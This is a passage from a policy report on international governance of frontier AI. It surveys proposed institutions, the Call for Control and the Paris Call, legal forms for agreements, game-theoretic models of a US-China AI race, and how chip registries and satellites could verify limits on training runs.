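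The conditional treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety* would go further and let such a network pause a company's work. But an institute has only the powers its own government gives it. Britain's institute can't order an American company to stop, and the American institute, CAISI, tests models under agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Each member country would need a law making the network's decisions binding.

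The United States and China could also manage without a new body, as they have so far with their incident channel. If they wanted a forum for settling disputes, they could copy the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1972. Small delegations met there in private to discuss whether each side was keeping to the new missile agreements. Lee (2026), in *Can a US-China AI hotline prevent the unthinkable?*, argues that emergency arrangements may be the minimum that states can agree on while wider regulation takes years.

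A channel between the United States and China would not warn other countries of an AI accident. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime provides a network of national contacts available at all hours. According to Just Security, an American law and policy site, only parties to the convention can use the network, and only for law enforcement. The United States is a party, but China is not. A similar network for AI accidents could start with the US-China channel and add other countries' contacts one at a time, without waiting for a treaty.

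| Design | Membership | Expertise | Company secrets | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA-style agency | Potentially almost every state | Must recruit it | An international staff would see them | Years to set up |
| Certification of states | Open to all, but the US would fail today | Mainly legal and regulatory | Stay with national regulators | Months or years per assessment |
| Belfield's institutions | Strongest for countries that import chips | National regulators and an agency | Mostly stay at home, except in the allied project | Years, though chip controls already exist |
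| Network of institutes | Mostly American allies so far | Strong | Each institute sees what companies show it | Months for a standard |
| US-China arrangement | Two states with most frontier developers | Depends on the offices they choose | Anything shared goes to the main rival | Hours for an alert |

No design does well on all four tests, which is another reason to divide the work among several bodies. The United States and China could exchange notices and alerts directly, the institutes could write standards with Chinese testers taking part, and a wider forum could convene governments. Only inspection has no obvious body to carry it out, because the states with the most to inspect are the least likely to admit foreign inspectors.

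### The Call for Control

On September 21, 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a short appeal to other leaders, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious accidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Støre compared this institution to the IAEA (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026).

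The institution would therefore do two of the four jobs and help with inspection, while governments and regional organisations handled accident reports. This division is sensible, but under a capability trigger governments would meet only after the dangerous model existed, and only if its developer told them about it.

The first 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. LaForge and Orr counted more than 30 leaders by the end of October. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first to sign, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). There is no sign that the United States or China has joined since. The appeal is not binding and sets no thresholds.

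Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil-rights group, objects that companies would carry on undisturbed during years of negotiation. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing laws on computer attacks and threatening executives with prison. His argument is a good reason to enforce those laws, but it leaves out China, and prosecution would come after the damage was done.

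### The United Nations, the G7 and the G20

France called a Security Council meeting on AI for September 23. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and secure channels for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to share information about threats.

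Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to develop these weapons by any means and requires states to stop people on their territory from doing so. A new agreement would add something only if it specified what governments must require of AI companies.

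The panel has 40 members and presents evidence but makes no policy recommendations. Tanner and colleagues report that its co-chairs feared recommendations would politicise the panel. Governments are supposed to discuss its findings at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brought together all 193 UN members in Geneva in July. In consultations beforehand, governments ranked building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The Dialogue is mandated to hold only one more session, in New York in May 2027. António Guterres, the secretary-general who has pressed hardest for a global system, leaves office at the end of December.

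Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai, in July 2025. A year later, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. Browne (2026), in *China’s maritime playbook for AI*, interprets it as part of a plan to make emerging economies dependent on Chinese open-weight models. Even if Browne is wrong, an organization meant to spread AI and based in one of the two countries that most need monitoring is unlikely to inspect frontier laboratories.

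The G7, a group of rich democracies, invited AI executives to its summit in Évian in June, where leaders discussed how to share information about incidents. The G7 could be the starting point for a technology stability board, which Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman proposed in 2023. They modelled it on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors dangers to the world's banks and agrees on standards that members apply through their own laws. The financial board began as a G7 forum in 1999, and the G20 enlarged it to include China after the 2008 crisis. It still has no treaty, and a board for AI could also add China later without one.

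Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that AI would be at the centre of it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to advance international standards and has offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China.

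President Macron of France brought governments and companies together on November 9 in a meeting of about 50 people, including the US treasury secretary. The meeting produced the Paris Call, whose signatories promised a common framework for evaluating models, a public collection of non-sensitive test results and better warnings of serious incidents, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Developers also promised ways to interrupt their models.

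Macron said everyone had made commitments, according to NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). But NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) lists only six countries as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Its list of ten companies includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

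### The American case against a global regulator

The Trump administration's objection is mainly about who has the right to regulate AI. Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", according to Anews' *‘US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026). He said that Americans' elected representatives will regulate on their behalf, and that other countries should do the same for their own people. He also said his government's first responsibility is to see that AI benefits American citizens and protects their liberty, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He argued that rapid progress is no reason to pause or to create new global structures, because the United States leads the field and has acted to keep development safe.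 In his view, countries should build their own expertise and share best practices.

Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

The point about accountability is serious, because if an agency's board ordered an American company to stop a training run, American voters could not remove the board. Most of its members would come from countries with no frontier laboratory, and those countries would give up little by voting for strict rules. Russia's delegate similarly said that states should decide at national level how to keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

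But national regulation gives American voters no say over Chinese laboratories. Kratsios's argument also depends on Congress regulating frontier models, and Congress has not yet passed a general law on them. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, replied that he suspected "certain major Powers" of wanting a monopoly.

The American objection applies mostly to a body that can give orders. Two days after Kratsios spoke, the White House announced the incident channel with China, so the administration accepts arrangements that leave every decision with governments. It might tolerate an office that passes on messages or compares test methods, but it would almost certainly reject one that licensed training runs.

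### Choosing a legal form

Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that technology executives' warnings demand urgent international legal efforts. Governments can choose from several instruments, which differ greatly in who has to approve them.

| Form | Binding under international law? | American approval | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Yes | Two-thirds of the Senate | New START |
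| Executive agreement | Yes | The president, sometimes with a majority of both houses | 1988 agreement on missile launches |
| Framework convention with protocols | Yes, with most hard duties in the protocols | Usually two-thirds of the Senate | 1985 ozone convention |
| Political commitment | No | The president | 2015 Iran nuclear deal |
| Security Council resolution | It can be | The president, through the US vote | Resolution 1540 |

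A treaty in the American sense would be difficult to pass. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the new Congress. If every senator voted, a treaty would need 67 votes, so at least 11 Republicans would have to support it. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, and it would be very unlikely to defy the leadership.

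An executive agreement binds the United States towards other countries as firmly as a treaty does, but it doesn't need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The 1988 US-Soviet agreement to give notice of missile launches took effect the day it was signed. A similar agreement would suit notices and alerts about AI. It would be less suitable for a cap on training, because a 1961 law requires a treaty or an act of Congress before the government can accept a militarily significant limit on American armaments. A cap that covered the Pentagon's models might well count as such a limit.

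A president's signature also would not give officials the power to demand information from OpenAI. That would take an ordinary law, which needs 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and either Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses to override his veto. Wiblin thinks mandatory incident reporting to Congress might attract enough votes even to override a veto.

Under a framework convention, states first agree on aims and a procedure for meeting, then negotiate the difficult duties in separate protocols. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes this for AI, with principles on sharing benefits, reducing global risks and making decisions legitimately, and an early protocol on public safety and security. The approach worked quickly for the ozone layer. In March 1985 states adopted a convention that set no limits on chemicals, and in September 1987 they adopted a protocol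 with limits. For climate change, they adopted a convention in 1992 and a protocol in 1997, but the United States never ratified the protocol.

The ozone protocol also lets a large majority of its parties tighten the limits on chemicals already covered if they cannot reach consensus, and the change binds all parties without a new round of ratification. An AI protocol could use the same rule to lower a cap on training compute as methods improve. But neither the United States nor China is likely to let other states outvote it on a limit, so each would probably demand a veto.

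Binding agreements can also take a long time to come into force. The Council of Europe opened the first binding AI treaty for signature in 2024, but two years later it still had too few ratifications to take effect, according to El Espectador's *ONU da alerta roja por uso de IA*. The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which are less sensitive subjects for armed forces than a limit on training would be.

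A political commitment is faster to conclude than a treaty and can still be detailed. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty, yet it ran to more than 100 pages and gave the IAEA more access to Iranian sites than before. But a political commitment is also easy to leave, and Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran deal in 2018. Treaties offer only slightly more protection against withdrawal. In 2019 he withdrew from a binding treaty on intermediate-range missiles after giving six months' notice.

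The Security Council can impose duties on every state with a single vote. In 2004 its Resolution 1540 required all countries to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists. A resolution on keeping stolen model weights from criminals and terrorists could work similarly, and would match the "protocol" on non-state actors that Bessent described in May. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France could each veto it, so it would have to address a danger that all five fear from someone outside the group.

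## Why rival states would join or stay out

Whatever its legal form, an agreement between rivals lasts only while each side would sooner keep it than break it. Sceptics give three reasons why no agreement to restrain frontier AI could last:

1. Each state gains more by racing than by restraint.
2. Neither can see the other cheat.
3. Neither can respond to cheating in time.

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, gave the second reason in September when he contrasted AI with the Cold War nuclear rivalry. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

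The argument holds only if states gain from racing and at least one of the other claims is also true. States that could detect cheating and punish it quickly could deter it, however tempting it was. If states did not gain from racing, few governments would want to cheat, even if they could hide it. Whether a government expects to gain depends largely on how dangerous it thinks the race is.

### A race between two states

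Suppose two equally advanced states each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a value of 6. A state that wins the race safely gets 10 and the loser gets 0. If there is a catastrophe, both lose 20. Each racing project has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, and holding back carries no risk. These numbers are illustrative.

A state that races against a restrained rival can expect:

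10(1 − p) − 20p = 10 − 30p

This is less than 6, the value of joint restraint, once *p* exceeds 4/30, or about 0.13.

If both race, they avoid catastrophe only if both projects go well, which has a probability of (1 − p)². Each state then has an even chance of winning, worth 5 on average, so each can expect:

5(1 − p)² − 20[1 − (1 − p)²] = 25(1 − p)² − 20

A state that holds back while its rival races can expect −20p, because it cannot win but still suffers if the rival's project fails.

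| Chance of catastrophe per project | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 7 | −2 | 0.25 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 15% | 6 | 5.5 | −3 | −1.94 | Do what the rival does |
| 25% | 6 | 2.5 | −5 | −5.94 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

At 10%, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both would be better off if both held back, but each does better by racing. At 15%, they are in a "trust dilemma", in which each wants to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Above 20%, each should hold back even if the other races.

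Two governments can therefore agree on every payoff and still disagree about which game they are playing. If American officials put the risk at 10% and Chinese officials put it at 15%, the Americans will race whatever China does. The Chinese would hold back if the Americans did, but will race once they expect the Americans to, so the less worried government determines the outcome for both.

Even when both states put the risk from AI at 15%, each should hold back only if it is at least 68% confident that its rival will do the same. If they put the risk at 18%, 23% confidence is enough. Evidence that AI is dangerous can therefore partly make up for weak evidence about what the rival will do.

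A larger prize also makes racing more attractive. If winning alone were worth 20 instead of 10, a state would race against a restrained rival unless *p* exceeded 0.35. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Someone who believes, like Trump, that whoever leads in AI "wins" may want to race despite knowing about the danger.

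*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states choosing whether to race or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and varies how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning. Both states pause if it would be bad enough and race if it would be mild enough. In between, they pause if they trust each other. When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the other races. A pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller, or when nobody is sure that superintelligence can be built.

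Roussel and colleagues concede that the conditions for a pause currently look limited, but argue that fear of losing control is rising. Two of them work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and their paper has not been peer reviewed. Their evidence comes mainly from open letters and opinion polls, so it provides little information about what the officials who would decide on a pause believe.

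### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential model of an AI race. Each team has a random level of skill and chooses a level of precaution between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its precaution, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's precaution is also its probability of avoiding disaster, so a winner with a precaution of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

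A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In this model, more enmity always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too.

The surprising result concerns information. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for two teams:

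| What the teams know | Enmity 1, skill varies from 0 to 2 | Enmity 0.5, skill varies from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 56% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 42% |

When teams know each other's skill, the stronger team always wins, but it takes only as much precaution as its lead allows, which is the lead divided by the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, its level of precaution is 0.3 and it accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If each team knows only its own skill, a strong team takes more care because it cannot tell when a rival is close behind.

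This is a warning about advance notice of training runs, because a government can learn from a notice how close its rival is. Governments already know a good deal about their own laboratories, so the first row of the table does not apply to them, and they can only choose between keeping that knowledge private and sharing it. Sharing is more dangerous in the high-enmity column and safer in the low-enmity column, where skill also varies less. The case for notice in this model is therefore stronger between moderately hostile rivals than between bitter ones.

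*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some support to the worry. Participants who lagged behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and participants also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. A government that learns from a notice that it is losing could react similarly, although volunteers in a simple game are a poor substitute for a government with advisers and a budget.

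The model leaves out agreements, which limits what it can show about notice of large training runs. Its teams cannot promise to take precautions or check whether a rival has taken them. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) summarises a later model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain.

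Notice of training runs is therefore riskiest when rivals agree on nothing else, and more useful when it helps them keep to an agreed limit. A notice that focuses on safeguards is also less risky because it reveals little about who is ahead.

Gan's own model covers three competing laboratories instead of states. Without a common rule, they get through the last stage before superhuman research ability in 18 months. A common rule extends that to 69 months and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so the size of the improvement is not a forecast. The more general result is that one laboratory slowing down alone achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down less than it does. This gives some support to Bessent's claim that the United States cannot usefully pause alone.

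### Whether a race to superintelligence defeats itself

The usual argument for racing is that the first state with superintelligence could dominate every other state. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept this for the sake of argument and try to show that it makes racing irrational. They assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about survival.

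On these assumptions, a state that races risks provoking a war. Its rival expects to lose the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, so it has a reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project is finished. The rival could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope to keep the war limited. The racing state avoids this danger only if its rival does not understand what is at stake, cannot find the project, or thinks it can win the race itself. If the rival thinks it can win, the race is close and the racing state may lose.

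The race also makes it harder to keep control of the AI. Superintelligence gives a decisive advantage only if its abilities grow so fast that other states cannot keep up, and rapid growth leaves little time to test or correct the system. Even if the state kept control, the people who run the system would have enormous power over their own country. Katzke and Futerman think American democracy would probably not survive this. They conclude that informed governments are in a trust dilemma and would prefer joint restraint if they could verify it.

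This argument works well against the belief that the winner takes everything, because a bigger prize also gives the loser more reason to attack. It is weaker against other reasons for racing. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma because the danger of domination is immediate while the danger from misaligned AI lies in the future. It measures a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that slows down alone always becomes less secure. But the formula has no term for a catastrophe, so its assumptions guarantee that racing is the best choice.

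Roussel and colleagues also treat the trust dilemma as one of several possibilities. In their model, states that are nearly equal may race even when they expect it to end badly, because each fears the other's first-mover advantage even more. They cite Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who challenge the assumption that winning would be decisive. If it is not, a state has less reason to race, but its rival also has less reason to attack.

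A government may want only a general technological lead, which Katzke and Futerman say it can pursue without racing to superintelligence. But the same companies, chips and training runs serve both purposes. A Chinese official who sees a run of 10^27 FLOP in Texas cannot easily tell whether the company wants to sell better office software or build a system that could disable China's missiles.

### What Washington and Beijing say they want

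American officials mostly talk as though they were in a prisoner's dilemma. Trump has argued that regulating AI could let China overtake the United States, and in September he wrote, "We are leading China, and all others." Sacks said that China had "already rejected" slowing down. American officials might still accept measures that let the United States keep its lead, such as the incident channel agreed later in September.

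Chinese officials have expressed fear of both AI and American intentions. Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, warned in September that powerful models from Anthropic and OpenAI could help attackers exploit weaknesses in China's critical infrastructure. He also worried about threats to political and ideological security, which a frontier safety agreement would not address and Washington does not want to help with.

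China's foreign ministry responded the next day to Amodei's essay on slowing AI development, condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" because it proposed ways to contain China. Beijing objects to measures that could stop it catching up, according to The Straits Times.

These statements are not a refusal to cooperate. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a Beijing security forum that the need for cooperation was growing. A social media account linked to state media wrote that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules worked equally well on its own companies. The Associated Press quotes both, though neither speaks for the government.

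A state in a trust dilemma might well ask its rival to go first, but so might a state that wanted to delay talks while it caught up. Washington could test Beijing's demand by applying a safety rule to its own companies and seeing whether Beijing responded. The United States would lose little by trying a federal duty to report containment failures, which would protect Americans even if China did nothing.

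### Copied models and restricted chips

Two disputes make each side doubt that the other wants safety for its own sake. On September 8, American agencies including the National Security Agency accused Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of copying American models through distillation. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying. China denies the accusation and has accused Washington of trying to monopolize the AI industry.

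The accusation that Chinese companies copy American models complicates the American case against pausing, though supporters of that case rarely mention it. American officials can hardly claim both that Chinese companies only copy and that they would pull ahead on their own. If the companies depend heavily on copying, an American pause would also slow them, because they would soon have nothing better to copy. If they can reach the frontier without copying, they could overtake the United States during a pause, but tighter protection of American models would do little to stop them.

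The dispute over chips is more serious because chips limit how much AI training a country can do. Days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres in other countries. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives such a company more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles.

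By that measure an H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 39 days but would need more than ten years for 10^26. The rule therefore covers clusters far smaller than those used for frontier training. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies there, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

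The rule could have a large effect on China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) reports these figures and describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held back new technology restrictions while China kept exporting critical minerals. Beijing could reasonably see the rule as a breach of that bargain.

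The Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed Commerce to issue it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this wording as a sign of disagreement between agencies. Bessent is therefore asking Beijing for transparency about accidents while his own department, the Treasury, helps restrict China's access to chips.

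On November 17 China's foreign ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But on November 19, the day the rule took effect, Xi and Trump promised greater cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

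Five days later, China extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until January 27. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, a metal used in semiconductors, so it temporarily gave up considerable leverage, as The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) explains. Beijing is waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule, and Xi wants stable relations before a leadership congress in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

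The two governments can evidently hold safety talks during a serious trade dispute. A limit on training would be harder than an emergency line to protect from such a dispute, because the limit would determine how much each side could gain from the chips they are arguing about.

### Why the leader and the follower see a freeze differently

The United States and China could each suspect that a proposed freeze was a trap. If governments stopped every company at its present level, the United States would keep its lead over China for as long as the agreement lasted. If they instead set a common ceiling at the level of the best American model, Chinese companies could keep training until they reached it, and the American lead would disappear.

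The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set unequal limits, allowing Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to each of the United States and Britain. Japan accepted the ratio but came to resent it, and in 1934 it gave notice that it would leave.

In the earlier example, suppose the leader would win an open race 80% of the time and each project has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If both race, the expected payoff is 5.27 for the leader and −0.15 for the follower. A settlement worth 6 to each would therefore benefit the follower much more than the leader. This may explain why American officials see little need for a deal.

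A freeze that preserved the lead might be worth 8 to the leader and 2 to the follower. Both would do better than in an open race. But if the follower could cheat and overtake a leader that had stopped, it could expect 8.5, so it would have a very strong reason to cheat. The leader would gain only 0.5 by cheating. Such a freeze therefore needs more checks on the follower, which is also the side more likely to resent them.

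Chip restrictions have a similar double effect. Amodei wants to slow China partly so that democracies can slow down too. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a large lead can make the leader willing to pause, but the follower may then race because it sees a chance to catch up. If the United States wants China to join a limit on training, it will probably have to offer something in return, such as relief from some chip restrictions for as long as China complies. Offering that relief may become harder in January, when the new Congress takes office, because Democrats have signalled that they will press for stricter controls.

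### Measures that need no bargain

Some safety measures are worthwhile for a state whatever its rival does. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls this approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would regulate and test its own models for its own security, and the two governments would exchange information about threats and good practice. Binding agreements would be welcome but not necessary.

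Sheehan thinks the United States and China could learn from each other. American researchers have more experience testing for dangerous abilities, such as finding new pathogens or escaping human control. Chinese regulators have spent four years building a system of mandatory registration, testing and technical standards without dramatically slowing innovation. He believes the United States could learn from how China writes and updates its technical rules, though he does not want it to copy China's control of speech.

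The exchanges would also help each government judge how seriously the other takes a danger, because officials who are bluffing about having a good test will struggle to answer detailed questions about it. Good answers do not prove that a government will act on the test's results, but without any information each side is likely to assume that the other is ignoring safety.

Sheehan opposes loosening chip controls in exchange for safety measures, because a government that tests its models only as a concession will probably do it badly. This makes sense for domestic testing, which benefits the country that does it, but is less convincing for a limit on training, which asks a country to give up something valuable. He admits that his approach may not be enough.

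A state can benefit from helping a rival with safety even if the rival gives nothing back. Suppose the two equal states in the original example are racing, and each project has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the United States gives China a method that cuts the Chinese risk to 5%, the probability that neither project causes a catastrophe rises from 72% to 81%, and the United States' expected value rises from −1.94 to 0.19. The United States would benefit even if the method also helped Chinese researchers work faster, as long as the American chance of winning stayed above about 24%.

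Safer methods could also weaken the case for restraint. If both states cut their risk from 15% to 10%, the trust dilemma in the table becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and each has more reason to race. This would matter if they were holding back, but both are racing now, so the lower risk leaves them better off.

The difficulty is finding research that improves safety much more than capability. Sheehan suggests that a method that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. In a 2025 paper, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Ben Bucknall and colleagues considered whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. They judged that verification methods and shared protocols might be suitable.

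Verification is a natural subject for joint research because neither side will trust a tool that only its rival has examined. American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988 for the same reason. Researchers from both sides could build a device that records how chips are used, then try to defeat it, using ordinary chips and a small public model. This would reveal little about either side's advanced systems, and shared protocols, such as a common format for reporting containment failures, would reveal even less.

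Tests for dangerous abilities need more care, because a set of tasks that measures whether a model can break into a power station also shows a developer what to train it to do. The two countries could exchange the rules for running such a test but keep their tasks secret.

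## Checking whether a state complies

David Sacks drew a practical conclusion from his claim that nobody can verify an AI commitment by China. The United States, he told Fox News, would be foolish to restrain itself and hand China the contest, as the Associated Press reported. His claim combines three questions:

- Can inspectors find a data centre that a state has not declared?
- Can they show that a declared data centre does only what the state says it does?
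- Can they do both without learning secrets that would harm the inspected state?

The Cold War comparison he used supports his case less than it seems to. Washington did not trust Moscow either, yet in 1972 the two governments limited their missiles without on-site inspections. They relied on satellites, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide what the agreements covered. Inspectors began visiting missile sites only under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. But satellites can identify a missile silo, while a data centre looks the same from above whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

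### How large a hidden run would be

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, one chip does about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP. A state that wanted to finish a secret run of 10^26 FLOP in that time would need:

10^26 ÷ (3.1 × 10^21) ≈ 32,000 chips

Those chips would draw about 44 megawatts by Epoch AI's method for estimating power. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs a hundredth of the chips and power, or about 320 chips and 0.44 megawatts.

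In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) study how detection gets harder as data centres shrink. They assume a lower power draw, about one kilowatt per chip, which would put the larger site at 32 megawatts. The table combines the calculation with their descriptions of the buildings.

| | 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 10^24 FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 32,000 | 320 |
| Cost of chips at $30,000 each | About $960 million | About $9.6 million |
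| Power | 32 to 44 megawatts | 0.32 to 0.44 megawatts |
| Cooling equipment | Rows of cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Much like that of a hotel or supermarket |
| Data centres to search worldwide | 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts | 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts |

A state could use fewer chips by training for longer. About 7,900 H100s could finish the larger run in a year, drawing about 11 megawatts, and 4,000 could finish it in two years. Better training methods would also reduce the number of chips needed. If they cut the computation needed by two-thirds each year, after two years about 3,600 chips could match the larger run's results in 90 days.

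### Finding undeclared data centres

The most direct way to prevent hidden data centres is to track the chips. In a chip registry, the factory records an identity number for every chip, and each owner reports where the chip is and when it moves, changes hands or is scrapped. Inspectors then visit a random sample of the registered chips to check that they are where their owners reported.

Suppose a state registers a million chips but secretly moves 32,000 of them to a hidden site. Each chip that inspectors sample at random has a 3.2% chance of being missing, so a sample of *n* chips has a 1 − 0.968^n chance of exposing the diversion. A sample of 100 gives a 96% chance. If the state moved only 320 chips, the same sample would give a 3% chance, and inspectors would have to check about 10,000 chips to reach 96%. The calculation assumes that nobody can forge a chip's identity. Chips could also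 report their own location, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) warns that an operator could tamper with the chip or fake the signal.

A registry is most reliable for new chips, because so few companies can make them. ASML and TSMC are bottlenecks, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that frontier chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for such chips is infeasible for now. The registry would also have to cover China's growing production, so inspectors would need access to Chinese chip factories.

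Chips already in use are harder to register. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Researchers could probably trace many of the other 4.5 million, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect around a million to remain unaccounted for. A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 3% of that million. If states could find all existing chips once and track every new one, they would not have to keep searching.

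States can search for data centres by satellite without anyone's permission. A data centre with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers, which help to identify it because only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have them. Joshua Clymer built a classifier that recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample but missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that detection works down to about 10,000 chips is based only on this study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

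Scher and Thiergart judge that states could use satellites to check compliance within a year. Infrared images can help, because a working data centre may stay at a nearly constant temperature all day. But satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others.

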